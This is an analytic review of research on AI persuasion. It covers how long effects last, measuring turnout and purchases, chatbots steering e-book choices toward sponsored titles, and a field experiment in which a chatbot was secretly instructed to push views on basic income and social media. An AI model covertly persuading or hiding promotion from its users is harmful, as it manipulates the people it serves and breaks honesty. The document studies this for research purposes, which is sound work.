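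AI kept 14% of its effect and the human persuaders kept 5%, but this gap is weak evidence that AI's persuasion lasts longer. If the human persuaders had also kept 14%, their effect at follow-up would have been 1.0 points instead of 0.4, a difference of only 0.6 of a point on a 100-point scale. Just after the conversations, the margin of error on the effect of a typical human group was about 1.5 points. With the same margin at follow-up, AI's retained share could be anywhere from 3% to 26%, and the humans' from −15% to 26%. Pooling the human groups narrows the humans' range, but the loss of participants and noisier answers after many months widen it again.

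AI can keep its lead over human persuaders without its persuasion being more durable, because the persuader with the larger initial effect will usually still be ahead later if both effects fade at the same rate. If both had kept 10% of their initial effects, AI would have led by about 0.6 points. The measured lead of 1.5 points is somewhat larger, but it is a small gain from a 14-minute conversation for a campaign choosing between AI and human persuaders.

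At least three in ten of the 4,055 people in the attitude experiments did not respond to the follow-up. This is less damaging than in most follow-ups because each participant had about four conversations on different issues, with a randomly assigned partner each time. When someone drops out, the data therefore usually lose both persuasive and control conversations. However, some people discussed the same issue in more than one experiment. A participant who counts as a control on the pension age may, in another experiment, have heard the case for raising it, which would make the lasting effects look smaller.

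The researchers had preregistered the four experiments but not the follow-up, so they could have seen the earlier results before deciding when to hold it, whom to include and how to combine the studies. But they reused the preregistered statistical models and changed only the outcome, which removes much of that freedom. They also had little reason to select for this result, since it doesn't make their main finding look more important.

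### Demand effects, shallow processing or forgetting

The researchers consider demand effects and shallow processing when interpreting the follow-up. To the extent that the AI's 1.9-point effect is real, it is evidence that the AI changed some minds, because a passing wish to please would not show up months later. Participants are also unlikely to have been repeating remembered answers, because each had about four issues to keep track of.

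The 11 points that disappeared are harder to explain. Some may have come from participants being polite, and the rest from persuasion that wore off. A follow-up survey one or two days after the conversation would help separate the two, because the effect of politeness should be gone by then, while most real persuasion should remain.

Politeness would also distort the comparison of retained shares. If it added 4 points to the immediate ratings for both AI and human persuaders, the real effects would have been 8.9 and 3.3 points, and the retained shares 21% and 12%. Subtracting the same amount from both immediate effects raises the retained share proportionally more for the smaller one, so part of the apparent difference in durability could be an artefact.

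Shallow processing means accepting a case without thinking it through. Under the elaboration likelihood model, a theory by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, people who weigh arguments carefully keep their new attitudes longer than people who rely on cues, such as how many arguments they have heard. An AI that makes 37 factual claims in 15 minutes gives its partner little time to weigh any of them. The amount of evidence may impress people at first, but months later they may have forgotten the evidence and no longer feel impressed by it.

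This explanation fits the size of the drop, but it fits the results for human persuaders less well. Debaters made only a handful of factual claims in each conversation, so people had more time to think about each one. If an overload of facts caused the fading, human persuasion should have lasted better than AI persuasion. The estimates suggest it lasted slightly less well, but they are too imprecise to rule the explanation out. The slowed-down AI offers a better test, because it made a third as many claims as the ordinary version and people were randomly assigned to one of the two. If overload caused the fading, the slowed-down AI should have kept a larger share of its effect.

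### A second pound

People from the Save the Children experiment received a new £1 bonus in the follow-up, a median of 4.5 months after their conversation, and again chose how much to donate. Donations did not differ detectably among those who had talked with AI, a canvasser or the control chatbot.

The follow-up could easily have missed a modest lasting effect. If the effect on donations had faded as much as the effect on attitudes, AI's effect would have shrunk from 21.3 percentage points to about 3. The margin of error on the original estimate was about 6 points with the full sample, so even a third of the effect, about 7 points, would have been hard to detect in a smaller sample.

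The second bonus also measures something different from a repeated attitude question. A person who is asked again about the pension age can report the same opinion, but a person who gave 80p in the spring may feel in September that they have already done their share. This would lower the persuaded group's donations even if the conversation had left them caring more about the charity. Save the Children keeps the first donation either way, but the follow-up did not find a lasting habit of giving, which is worth far more to a charity than a single pound.

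## Votes, sharing, purchases and vaccinations

Most AI persuasion experiments record only what people say. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) complain that most studies treat persuasion as a single end-point, such as immediate attitude change, stated preferences or voting intentions, none of which is an action. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) likewise say that earlier work mostly measured opinions with questionnaires. These are general descriptions rather than counts, but they fit the experiments covered so far, in which the main exceptions were petition signatures and donations.

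Even studies that aim for better outcome measures often rely on hypothetical behaviour. Carrillo and colleagues had 770 Italians talk with a chatbot once a week for four weeks about climate change, health misinformation or maths anxiety. After each conversation, participants said how they would split €100 between themselves and a charity, but no money changed hands.

Carrillo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that found AI was about as persuasive as people overall, but weaker at changing intentions than at changing attitudes. If effects shrink between attitudes and intentions, they may shrink again between intentions and behaviour. To find out, researchers have to record the behaviour itself, which is harder for some behaviours than for others.

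### Turnout is public but votes are secret

In the United States, official voter files list who is registered and whether each person voted in a given election. Researchers who know participants' names and addresses can use these files to check whether they voted, instead of relying on self-reports. According to Vote Forward, which runs randomised trials of letters encouraging people to vote, states and data vendors take a few months to finalise the records.

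No record shows whom anyone voted for, so researchers can either ask people, as Lin and colleagues did, or turn an opinion into an imaginary vote. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, for example, counted support for a basic income of $1,500 a month as a vote for a hypothetical ballot proposal. To measure the effect on real votes, researchers would have to randomise whole precincts, the small areas for which officials publish results, and compare the totals. Most voters in a precinct would never talk with the chatbot, so even a strong effect on those who did would barely change the total.

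The closest thing to a turnout test of a chatbot predates modern language models. Mann (2020), in *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?*, analysed an experiment by Resistbot, a service that lets Americans contact their elected officials by text message. Before a 2019 election, Resistbot reminded some of its users to vote and told them where and when they could do so. This raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points. Resistbot's own experiments in 2018 had found smaller but statistically significant increases. (Resistbot supplied the data and paid Mann less than $2,500, but had no right to review the paper.)

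That is a respectable effect for an automated message. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (2026) describes a smaller benefit from ordinary campaign texts. But Resistbot's users had already chosen to use a political service, so they were probably easier to mobilise than most people. The reminder also wasn't meant to change anyone's opinion, so we can learn little about persuasion from the result.

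Experiments with newer chatbots have relied on what voters report. Ash, Galletta and Opocher built BallotBot, which used the official voter guide to answer questions about California's November 2024 ballot measures. They randomly assigned Californian voters to BallotBot or an ordinary digital guide and surveyed them three times around election day. BallotBot improved users' answers to detailed questions about the measures but had no clear effect on their reported turnout or vote choices. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports that a different chatbot raised stated intentions to vote in a test on 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas.

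The two experiments cannot show whether people acted on their intentions, because they used different chatbots and BallotBot's comparison group also had a voter guide. Neither chatbot was designed to persuade. No experiment appears to have checked official turnout records after persuasive conversations with a modern language model.

Survey results may not carry over to the field, as an experiment without AI suggests. AAAS's *Public information campaign mostly fails to enhance trust in elections* summarises a field experiment by Thad Kousser and colleagues among conservative voters in Texas during the 2024 presidential election. Information meant to build trust in elections did not raise turnout or general confidence in elections, although similar messages had produced large positive effects in recent survey experiments.

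### What AI texting companies claim

Campaigns are already using language models without this evidence. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of campaigns in the 2026 midterms used them to text with voters, mostly to learn what voters cared about and sometimes to change their minds. One was the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia.

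Companies that sell these systems report how many people reply. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), Marty Santalucia of the firm Vector Political says that 5–10% of people respond to texts and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more. He also says that the firm had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per 100 texts. These figures are compatible if he counts only the longer exchanges as conversations, or if the firm texts each person several times. A reply rate therefore depends heavily on what the company counts.

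In a larger example, a group called Defend Our Courts used an AI assistant to support Chris Taylor, the liberal candidate for the Wisconsin Supreme Court, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). By the group's count, more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%. Taylor won easily, but that doesn't show that the chatbot helped. To measure its effect, the group would have had to leave a random set of voters uncontacted and compare them with the rest.

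None of these numbers measures persuasion. People who reply to a political text are probably more interested in the election than people who ignore the text, so they would vote at a higher rate even if the chatbot had no effect. Independent checks are also difficult because, as Santalucia told NPR, the firms' clients are reluctant to go public.

### How many people a turnout experiment needs

Suppose that half of a group of registered voters would normally vote and that a conversation with a chatbot raises this to 51%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need approximately

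people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is turnout in the control group and p₂ is turnout in the persuaded group. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With turnout of 50% and 51%, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2499) ÷ 0.01², which gives about 39,200 people per group, or 78,400 in total.

| Turnout in control group | Turnout in persuaded group | People needed per group |
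|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 39,200 |
| 80% | 81% | 24,600 |
| 50% | 51.8% (the Resistbot effect) | 12,100 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,600 |

Attitude experiments need far fewer participants than voting experiments. To detect a 5-point effect on a 0–100 agreement scale with an SD of 25, researchers need about 75 people per group if ratings before and after the conversation correlate at 0.9. This is the main reason so many experiments measure attitudes and so few measure voting.

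Voter files also record whether people voted in past elections, which partly makes up for the lack of a first measurement. If past voting explained 30% of the variation in turnout, the required sample would fall by 30%, to about 27,400 people per group. That is still a large experiment, but organisations that specialise in turnout do run them. The Environmental Voter Project (2025) assigned 121,256 New York City voters to a campaign of advertisements and phone calls and 21,208 to a control group. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 1 percentage point.

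Conversations cost more to deliver than advertisements, which can reach 121,256 people cheaply. Chen and colleagues estimated that the cheapest chatbot conversation cost $2.39 per person, or about $187,000 for 78,400 people. That price was for Prolific participants, whom researchers could not look up in a voter file because they are anonymous.

Recruiting people from the voter file solves the matching problem, but few people accept the invitation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* sent 4.97 million invitations to registered voters and enrolled 4,423 people, about one for every 1,100 invitations. At that rate, the turnout experiment would need about 88 million invitations. More people would presumably agree to a single conversation than to three months with an unfamiliar chatbot, but the response rate would have to be far higher to make the experiment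 easy.

Campaign texting has the opposite problem, because it reaches many people but few reply. If the Wisconsin conversations had raised turnout by 10 percentage points among the 0.9% who replied, the average effect across everyone who received a text would be 0.09 points. To detect that effect, an experiment comparing voters who were sent texts with voters who weren't would need about 4.7 million people in each of its two groups, far more in total than the population of Wisconsin.

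A much better design would wait until voters reply, then randomly assign them to a full conversation with the chatbot or a short answer with the polling hours. This resembles Broockman and Kalla's comparison of people who opened the door to a canvasser. With 10,000 repliers split evenly, researchers could detect a difference in turnout of about 2.8 percentage points. A texting company could do this at almost no extra cost if it could match phone numbers to voter records. The result would apply only to people who reply, but a chatbot can't talk to anyone else.

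### Sharing

There is no public record of who shared what, and researchers can see private posts only if a platform or the participants give them access. They therefore tend to ask people how willing they are to share. In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) asked 576 Americans to rate from 1 to 7 how willing they were to share information about climate change. Some had talked with one of five AI characters about sustainable consumption, and others had no conversation. None of the characters made a detectable difference to willingness to share.

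Willingness to share is a particularly weak proxy for actual sharing, because other people see what a participant posts. A participant can tell a researcher that they would share an article about plastic waste, then decide that their friends would find it preachy. Researchers could measure sharing more directly by giving each participant a unique link and counting how many other people open it. Friends who click on the link don't know what the experiment is about, so their clicks can't come from a wish to please the researchers. The count would miss posts whose links nobody opened, but those matter less.

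### Choosing a book with a chatbot's help

The best evidence on purchases comes from the e-book experiments by Salvi and colleagues. Each of the 2,012 participants, all frequent e-book readers, picked one book from a real Kindle catalogue to receive after the study. For each participant, the researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

Because the sponsored books were chosen at random, they were on average no better or worse than the others, so people who ignored the promotion would pick one about 20% of the time. This baseline makes the result unusually easy to interpret, and the researchers didn't need to first measure what participants wanted to read.

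| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first but described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made no significant difference. Telling the chatbot to persuade added 34.4 percentage points, and the five language models didn't differ significantly in how well they persuaded. The label and warning lowered the figure by 5.7 points, which was not significant. The true reduction could be anywhere from zero to about 12 points, based on the published standard errors, so labels may help somewhat, but they clearly left most of the effect in place.

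Demand effects are an unlikely explanation. When the chatbot was persuading without a label, only 22.3% of participants noticed any bias or promotion, and participants who didn't know that some books were sponsored couldn't have chosen them to please the researchers. Some may have taken the recommendation to save themselves the trouble of searching, but that would still be a real effect on behaviour.

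Participants did not pay for the book, however. To see how much they valued it, Salvi and colleagues let them swap it for $1. In each condition, between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, and the differences were not significant. The researchers take this as a sign of conviction, because people who had merely gone along with the chatbot should have been more likely to take the dollar.

The argument has some force, but the same figures show that about two thirds of participants thought their book was worth less than a dollar. Each condition had roughly 400 people, so the study could easily have missed a difference of 5 or 6 percentage points in how many kept the book. A seller would most like to know how many people both chose a sponsored book and kept it. If people kept sponsored books as often as others, at about 35%, the share would be 21% with the persuasive chatbot and 8% with the search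 engine. The ratio between the two would be the same as for choosing a sponsored book, but about four in five chatbot users would leave without one.

The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it before, compared with 1.2 points in the search engine condition. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along, which suggests that many had paid them little attention.

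People are easy to persuade about e-books because most have no firm view about which of several unfamiliar novels to read, and they lose nothing by choosing badly. The experiment is good evidence that chatbots can steer small purchases between similar products, but much weaker evidence about cars or mortgages, where buyers have more reason to check what they are told.

### Environmental behaviour, real and simulated

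Studies of environmental behaviour often rely on questionnaires, even when "behaviour" is in the title. In Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, 1,200 American adults either read a persuasive text about climate change and plastic or discussed the subject with a chatbot for five rounds. The outcomes included self-reported use of single-use plastic, intentions, and a task in which participants picked products from a set of twelve. The researchers did not directly observe how much plastic participants used.

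They also put the same questions to language models playing two sets of participants: "simulated" ones with the traits of the real participants, and "synthetic" ones with invented profiles. After the non-personalised chat, support for climate policies rose by about 1.4 points out of 100 among real people, 5.0 among simulated participants and 10.1 among synthetic ones. The published version, *From Synthetic to Human* (2025), says the real participants' attitudes "barely shift".

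This result is a reason not to use simulated participants as a shortcut, even though real behaviour is so expensive to measure. The exaggeration would be tolerable if the simulations ranked the persuasion strategies correctly. But across the four strategies that Doudkin and colleagues tested, synthetic and human support for climate policies after the intervention correlated at −0.91, so strategies that did well with simulated participants tended to do badly with people. With only four data points, this could be chance (p = 0.09), but it is no evidence that the simulations work. The researchers had also used 15,000 simulated interactions to choose those four strategies, so they may have discarded others that would have worked better on humans.

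Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn found larger effects on people, though the purchase was again simulated. Participants chose between two products at the same price, one with less packaging, in each of four categories such as shampoo and fruit. They made these choices before and after talking with an AI character for at least five minutes. Four of the five characters were speaking avatars: a beluga whale, the activist Greta Thunberg, the actress Emma Watson and an unnamed woman. The fifth was a text chatbot.

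| | Rise in sustainable choices (out of 4) | Adjusted difference from no conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Greta Thunberg | 1.07 | 0.61 |
| Emma Watson | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Unnamed woman | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Text chatbot | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| No conversation | 0.57 | – |

The control group (bottom row) talked with nobody but still made 0.57 more sustainable choices the second time, perhaps because they had just answered a long questionnaire about the environment and could guess what the task was about. Without that group, the text chatbot would have looked quite effective. The avatars beat the control group, but the purchases were imaginary, and there was no detectable effect on how much of a bonus participants said they would donate to a climate cause.

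About two months later, 287 people (49.8%) did the task again. The beluga group made 0.66 more sustainable choices than the control group (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.10), and no other group differed significantly from the control group. The retained share was 134% (0.66 divided by the immediate 0.49), which reflects imprecise estimates rather than a growing effect. Participants could also have had another conversation with the same character in August, so the follow-up doesn't isolate the effect of the first conversation. The researchers did not establish that the beluga outperformed the other avatars.

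### Vaccination, rare events and ethics

As with voting, third parties keep records of vaccination. Researchers with permission to consult clinic records or immunisation registries can check who received a dose instead of relying on stated intentions.

Effects on vaccination are hard to detect because few people get a particular vaccine in any given month. Suppose that 2% of a control group would do so and that a chatbot increases this by a tenth, to 2.2%. Researchers would need about 80,600 people per group to detect the increase. If the starting rate were 50%, they would need only about 1,600 per group to detect an increase of a tenth, to 55%. Researchers can improve their odds of detecting an effect by recruiting people who are due for a vaccine and undecided about it, but the results then apply only to such people.

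Privacy concerns make recruitment harder still. To check a registry or voter file, researchers need participants' names, so their dataset links identifiable people to their medical or political views. Some people will refuse to take part for that reason. If they refuse before random assignment, the comparison between groups remains fair, but the participants will be more trusting than the public and perhaps easier to persuade.

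Researchers can encourage people to vote or get vaccinated and then count how many do, but it would be unethical to talk people out of a vaccine to see how many go without it. Lin and colleagues' chatbots did discourage some Americans from voting, but participants learned about the persuasion before election day, so the researchers couldn't use turnout records to measure the effect the chatbots would have had without that disclosure.

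## Eight weeks of ordinary chatbot use

In nearly all the experiments so far, participants discussed an issue because the researchers had chosen it. Few people open a chatbot at home to debate policy, so a company that wanted to influence its users would have to slip politics into conversations about other things. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the psychologist Jacob Teeny imagines someone asking a chatbot about dinner and being told that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite.

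Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested covert AI persuasion in a preregistered field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). They built their own chatbot and gave it to registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After people had used it for about four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for the next eight weeks. A covert group of 1,422 used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. A control group of 1,106 used the unmodified chatbot. The other 632 also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation at the end in which an AI openly tried to change their mind about basic income.

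### How often the subject came up

The covert version differed from the ordinary one only in a hidden instruction to watch for conversations that already touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, mention basic income as one policy idea, and add a sentence or two for or against it. The chatbot could do this at most once per conversation, and only if a natural opening came up. It argued against basic income with 903 people, nearly all of them supporters, and for it with 519.

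Participants had 202,521 conversations during the eight weeks, or roughly 64 each. In the covert group, the chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, or around two per person. Some mentions were too hedged to count as an argument, and the average participant had only 1.2 conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. About 60% of the covert group encountered the topic at all.

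Ordinary use would probably have produced even fewer mentions. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. In September, the researchers also added a daily news story and suggested conversation starters to every version of the chatbot, chosen to create openings to discuss basic income. Exposure had grown slowly until then. During the first week, the subject came up for 29% of people due to hear the case for basic income and 16% of the larger group due to hear the case against it.

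### A small effect and a familiar one

The main outcome combined three questions, each answered on a five-point scale: whether the federal government should provide a basic income that covers shelter, healthcare and food, whether it should pay all adult citizens about $1,500 a month, and whether every citizen should have a guaranteed income to live on. The researchers scored the answers so that a positive number means movement towards the side the chatbot argued for. Weekly surveys repeated the first question alongside others about policy and AI.

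In the final survey, participants answered all three questions, had a chat, and then answered them again. The third group's chat was openly persuasive, while the control group's wasn't meant to persuade. The study measured the covert group's effect from the answers before the chat and the open conversation's effect from the answers after it. About 81% of each group responded, so attrition is unlikely to have distorted the comparison.

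| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in SD (95% interval) | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.358 (0.305 to 0.412) |
| Approximate equivalent on a 0–100 scale | 1.2 points | 12 points |
| Effect on one question read as yes or no | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation's effect of 12 points is close to the 12.9 that AI achieved against human debaters, so the conversation is a fair stand-in for the survey experiments. The covert effect is about a tenth as large and barely distinguishable from zero. It is significant on the one-sided test the researchers had registered (p = 0.025), which checks only for movement in the expected direction, but its ordinary two-sided confidence interval starts at zero. The tenfold ratio is therefore very uncertain. If the covert effect were at the top of its interval, the open conversation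 would have been only about five times as effective.

The models were able to persuade people. Before the launch, Velez and colleagues had 1,000 people on Prolific talk with a model about basic income or an unrelated topic. A single conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5. The registered voters, who talked with a mix of the same two models, moved by only 0.36 SD. They may have settled on an answer after months of weekly questions about basic income. People on Prolific may also be easier to persuade, in which case survey experiments there overstate persuasion even among people who have the conversation.

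### Assigned to persuasion, or reached by it

The 0.034 SD is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes people who saw nothing about basic income. It is the right estimate for predicting what would happen if a company changed its chatbot's instructions, but it doesn't measure how much the message changed the attitudes of the people who received it.

To estimate that, the researchers divided the effect by the increase in the share of people reached. Assignment to the covert version raised the share who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points among those who answered the final survey:

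effect on people reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067 SD

The published figure, which uses unrounded inputs, is 0.068 SD (interval 0.000 to 0.136). The calculation assumes that the instruction had no effect on people who had no persuasive conversation, so the whole average effect must come from the rest. This assumption may not quite hold, since some people saw only a hedged mention that didn't count as persuasive. If those mentions also changed minds, the division overstates the effect of the persuasive conversations.

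Everyone assigned to the open conversation in the survey received it, so 0.36 SD needs no such correction. Among people reached, the gap is therefore about fivefold instead of tenfold. Lack of exposure explains much of the difference, but far from all of it.

People reached by the covert version also read less about basic income than those in the open conversation. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences naming basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. They had about 2.7 persuasive conversations each, so they may have read around 150 such words over eight weeks. That is about 70% of the open conversation's total, but the effect was only about 19% as large. However, these counts leave out sentences that argue for basic income without naming it, and the open conversation probably had many more of those. Participants also gave the open conversation their full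 attention, whereas someone asking for help with a budget may skim past a remark about cash payments.

The researchers also looked for a dose effect. They replayed each person's conversations from before the covert persuasion started to predict how many openings the covert chatbot would find. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded. The effect changed by an estimated −0.003 SD for each standard deviation of predicted exposure (interval −0.045 to 0.038). If persuasion had grown in proportion to the number of conversations, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD more than the bottom third, or roughly 0.014 SD per standard deviation of exposure. That value is well within the interval, so the experiment could not have detected a proportional dose effect.

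### Minutes against weeks

Participants answered the final questions minutes after the open conversation, but often days or weeks after the chatbot last covertly mentioned basic income, so fading must explain some of the fivefold gap. If the open conversation's effect had faded to about 40% after a month, as the effect of GPT-4o's policy conversations did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, it would have fallen from 0.36 SD to 0.14 SD, twice the effect of the covert mentions on the people they reached. A month is a generous allowance for fading, because many of the covert mentions came in the last three weeks.

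Velez and colleagues tried to address this with an analysis they hadn't planned. They looked separately at people who, shortly before the final survey, had a conversation on a topic where the covert chatbot could have brought up basic income.

| Opening before the final survey | Respondents | Effect of assignment (SD) | Effect on people reached (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours | 623 | 0.099 | 0.14 |
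| Within seven days | 1,834 | 0.059 | 0.087 |
| All respondents | 2,566 | 0.034 | 0.068 |

The pattern looks like fading, and even the largest figure, 0.14 SD, is only about two fifths of the open conversation's effect. But the researchers warn against treating these estimates as causal, because the groups depend on what participants did after the experiment started. A chatbot that keeps mentioning basic income might prompt some people to ask more about the economy and put others off the subject. Covert participants who had a recent opening would then differ from control participants who had one. Those with an opening in the last day also probably had more openings overall, so the estimates don't separate the effect of recency from that of dose.

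A later survey of the open-conversation group would have been much better evidence. The researchers planned one for four weeks after the first but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. The 0.36 SD effect might have shrunk to 0.14 SD or barely changed, and a fair comparison with covert mentions from a month earlier depends on how much of the effect lasted.

Demand effects may also widen the gap, because only the open-conversation group answered the questions right after an obvious attempt at persuasion. If politeness accounts for 3 of that group's 12 points, the conversation's real effect is 9 points, and the true ratio is smaller than the measured one.

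### A stronger covert effect on social media

The same participants had been in another covert experiment before the main study. From 21 to 29 July, the researchers randomly assigned all 4,423 people on the platform to a chatbot instructed either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The instructions applied only when social media came up. Participants then rated five statements on the subject in their weekly surveys.

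While the instructions were active, the persuasive version moved opinion by 0.168 SD, about five times the effect of eight weeks on basic income. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101 SD, about 60% of the original effect. It stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 SD from the fifth to the eighth week, and by the ninth it was 0.03 SD and no longer significant.

This result seems to conflict with the paper's title. The July instruction was far less restrained than the one on basic income. It required the chatbot to make the full case for social media, avoid volunteering harms, return to the benefits when a user objected and steer web searches towards favourable evidence. The small effect on basic income may therefore be due as much to the restrained instruction as to the limits of covert persuasion. But the comparison group's chatbot discussed the harms of social media and may have moved people's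 views in the opposite direction. Velez and colleagues also measured the July effect while the instructions were still running or had only just ended, and they had not preregistered the experiment.

Most of the change came from two statements about harm. Agreement that scientists consider social media harmful was 0.19 SD lower at first and 0.11 SD lower eight weeks later. Agreement that heavy use harms young people fell by almost as much at first and was 0.07 SD lower eight weeks later. This is consistent with changes in factual beliefs lasting longer than changes in opinions. However, the difference between 0.11 and 0.07 is well within the margin of error, and whether social media harms young people is partly a question of fact.

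### What participants noticed

The covert persuasion was hard, but not impossible, to notice. Compared with the control group, the covert group rated the chatbot 0.13 SD higher on seeming to try to persuade them and 0.12 SD higher on feeling biased. Each difference is about an eighth of a step on a five-step scale. The corresponding differences for the open conversation were 1.55 and 1.28 SD. Weekly questions about basic income may have helped the covert group notice, since people who have just answered a question on a policy are more likely to pay attention when a chatbot brings it up.

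People in the covert group were also slightly less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it (0.11 SD on each). Velez and colleagues conclude that covert persuasion could drive customers away. But these are stated intentions, and the participants' behaviour doesn't support them. The covert group sent about 4 fewer messages each over the eight weeks, with an interval from 14.5 fewer to 6.5 more, and its trust in the chatbot was no lower. However, participants earned $4 a week for using the chatbot, which gave them a reason to continue, and users of a free product with several competitors might leave sooner.

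A more forceful instruction would presumably annoy more people. To test this, the researchers generated replies to 437 real opening messages using the open conversation's instruction. A model trained to predict which replies people prefer rated the covert replies 0.41 SD higher on average than these. But no human users compared the replies, so the result only suggests how much user approval a company would lose by making its chatbot argue harder.

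### Does a survey effect predict influence?

Velez and colleagues' experiment appeared during a debate about whether laboratory persuasion matters outside the laboratory. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and considers it harder to get someone's attention or shift an opinion they already hold. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* likewise lists the difficulty of reaching target audiences among its reasons for thinking that people have overestimated AI's influence on elections. The UK AI Security Institute helped run the largest survey experiments, yet its *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes the extent to which people would voluntarily hold long persuasive conversations as uncertain.

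Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further, arguing that study results do not translate into real-world persuasion at all. His main evidence is the 2026 US midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, who lost badly and did worse than the polls had predicted. In one campaign that used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of targeted voters replied. He adds that none of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject had gained traction with real audiences.

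The reply rate is good evidence about exposure, and is consistent with the small number of Meta users who answered Chen and colleagues' advertisements for a political chat. The other evidence is weaker. The failure of an AI-made advertisement tells us little about conversations. An election result can't show what the Republicans' vote would have been without the spending, and a polling error of four points has many possible causes. OpenAI's first report dates from 2024, before the models that beat expert debaters. The lack of a visible effect is evidence against AI persuasion already swinging elections by large margins, but nobody could detect an effect of half a percentage point in those results.

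In at least one case, however, a model did better in the field than in a test. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) compares two evaluations of GPT-4o on arguments from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Paid raters in OpenAI's internal test put the model at about the 78th percentile of human writers. When researchers from Zurich secretly posted its arguments on the forum, it reached the 98th. Some of those posts used invented identities, such as a trauma counsellor, which an ethical experiment would not allow. Linch still gives more weight to the apparent lack of influence elsewhere, and places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional persuader. The forum's users also want to hear the argument, and Simon says such people are scarce.

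Velez and colleagues acknowledge that exposure could grow as people use chatbots for more of their lives. The effect of that growth would depend on the kind of exposure. If the covert chatbot had made the same brief remarks to everyone in its group, the effect would have doubled to about 0.07 SD, a fifth of the open conversation's 0.36 SD. More frequent remarks might raise it towards the 0.14 SD seen among people with a recent opening, if that figure is real. Users would have to spend several minutes discussing the issue for the effect to come near 0.36 SD.

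Some people already discuss politics with chatbots. In the last week of September 2026, according to Anthropic figures that the researchers cite, elections and voting made up 0.51% of US conversations with Claude, and the broader category of politics, public policy and social issues made up 5.75%. Someone with 64 conversations in eight weeks would have three or four in the broader category, compared with the 1.2 persuasive conversations in the covert group. A company willing to slant all of them would have more and better opportunities to persuade than the experiment's chatbot did. It would also leave more evidence, because outside auditors can ask a chatbot the same questions repeatedly and look for changes in its answers.

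The researchers point out that even a small effect could matter in a close election. But the chatbot argued against each person's own view, so their estimate of 1 percentage point includes both supporters who turned against basic income and opponents who came to support it. A company that pushed everyone the same way could win over only those who didn't already agree. If they were half of its users and moved by the same 1 point, the overall shift would be half a point, and the researchers expect less than that on polarised issues. The effect could also be larger outside the study, because participants had known the chatbot for only a few weeks and had joined knowing they might be exposed to persuasive information. Such warnings weaken persuasion, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found with a much more explicit one, and people who have relied on the same assistant for years may be less guarded.
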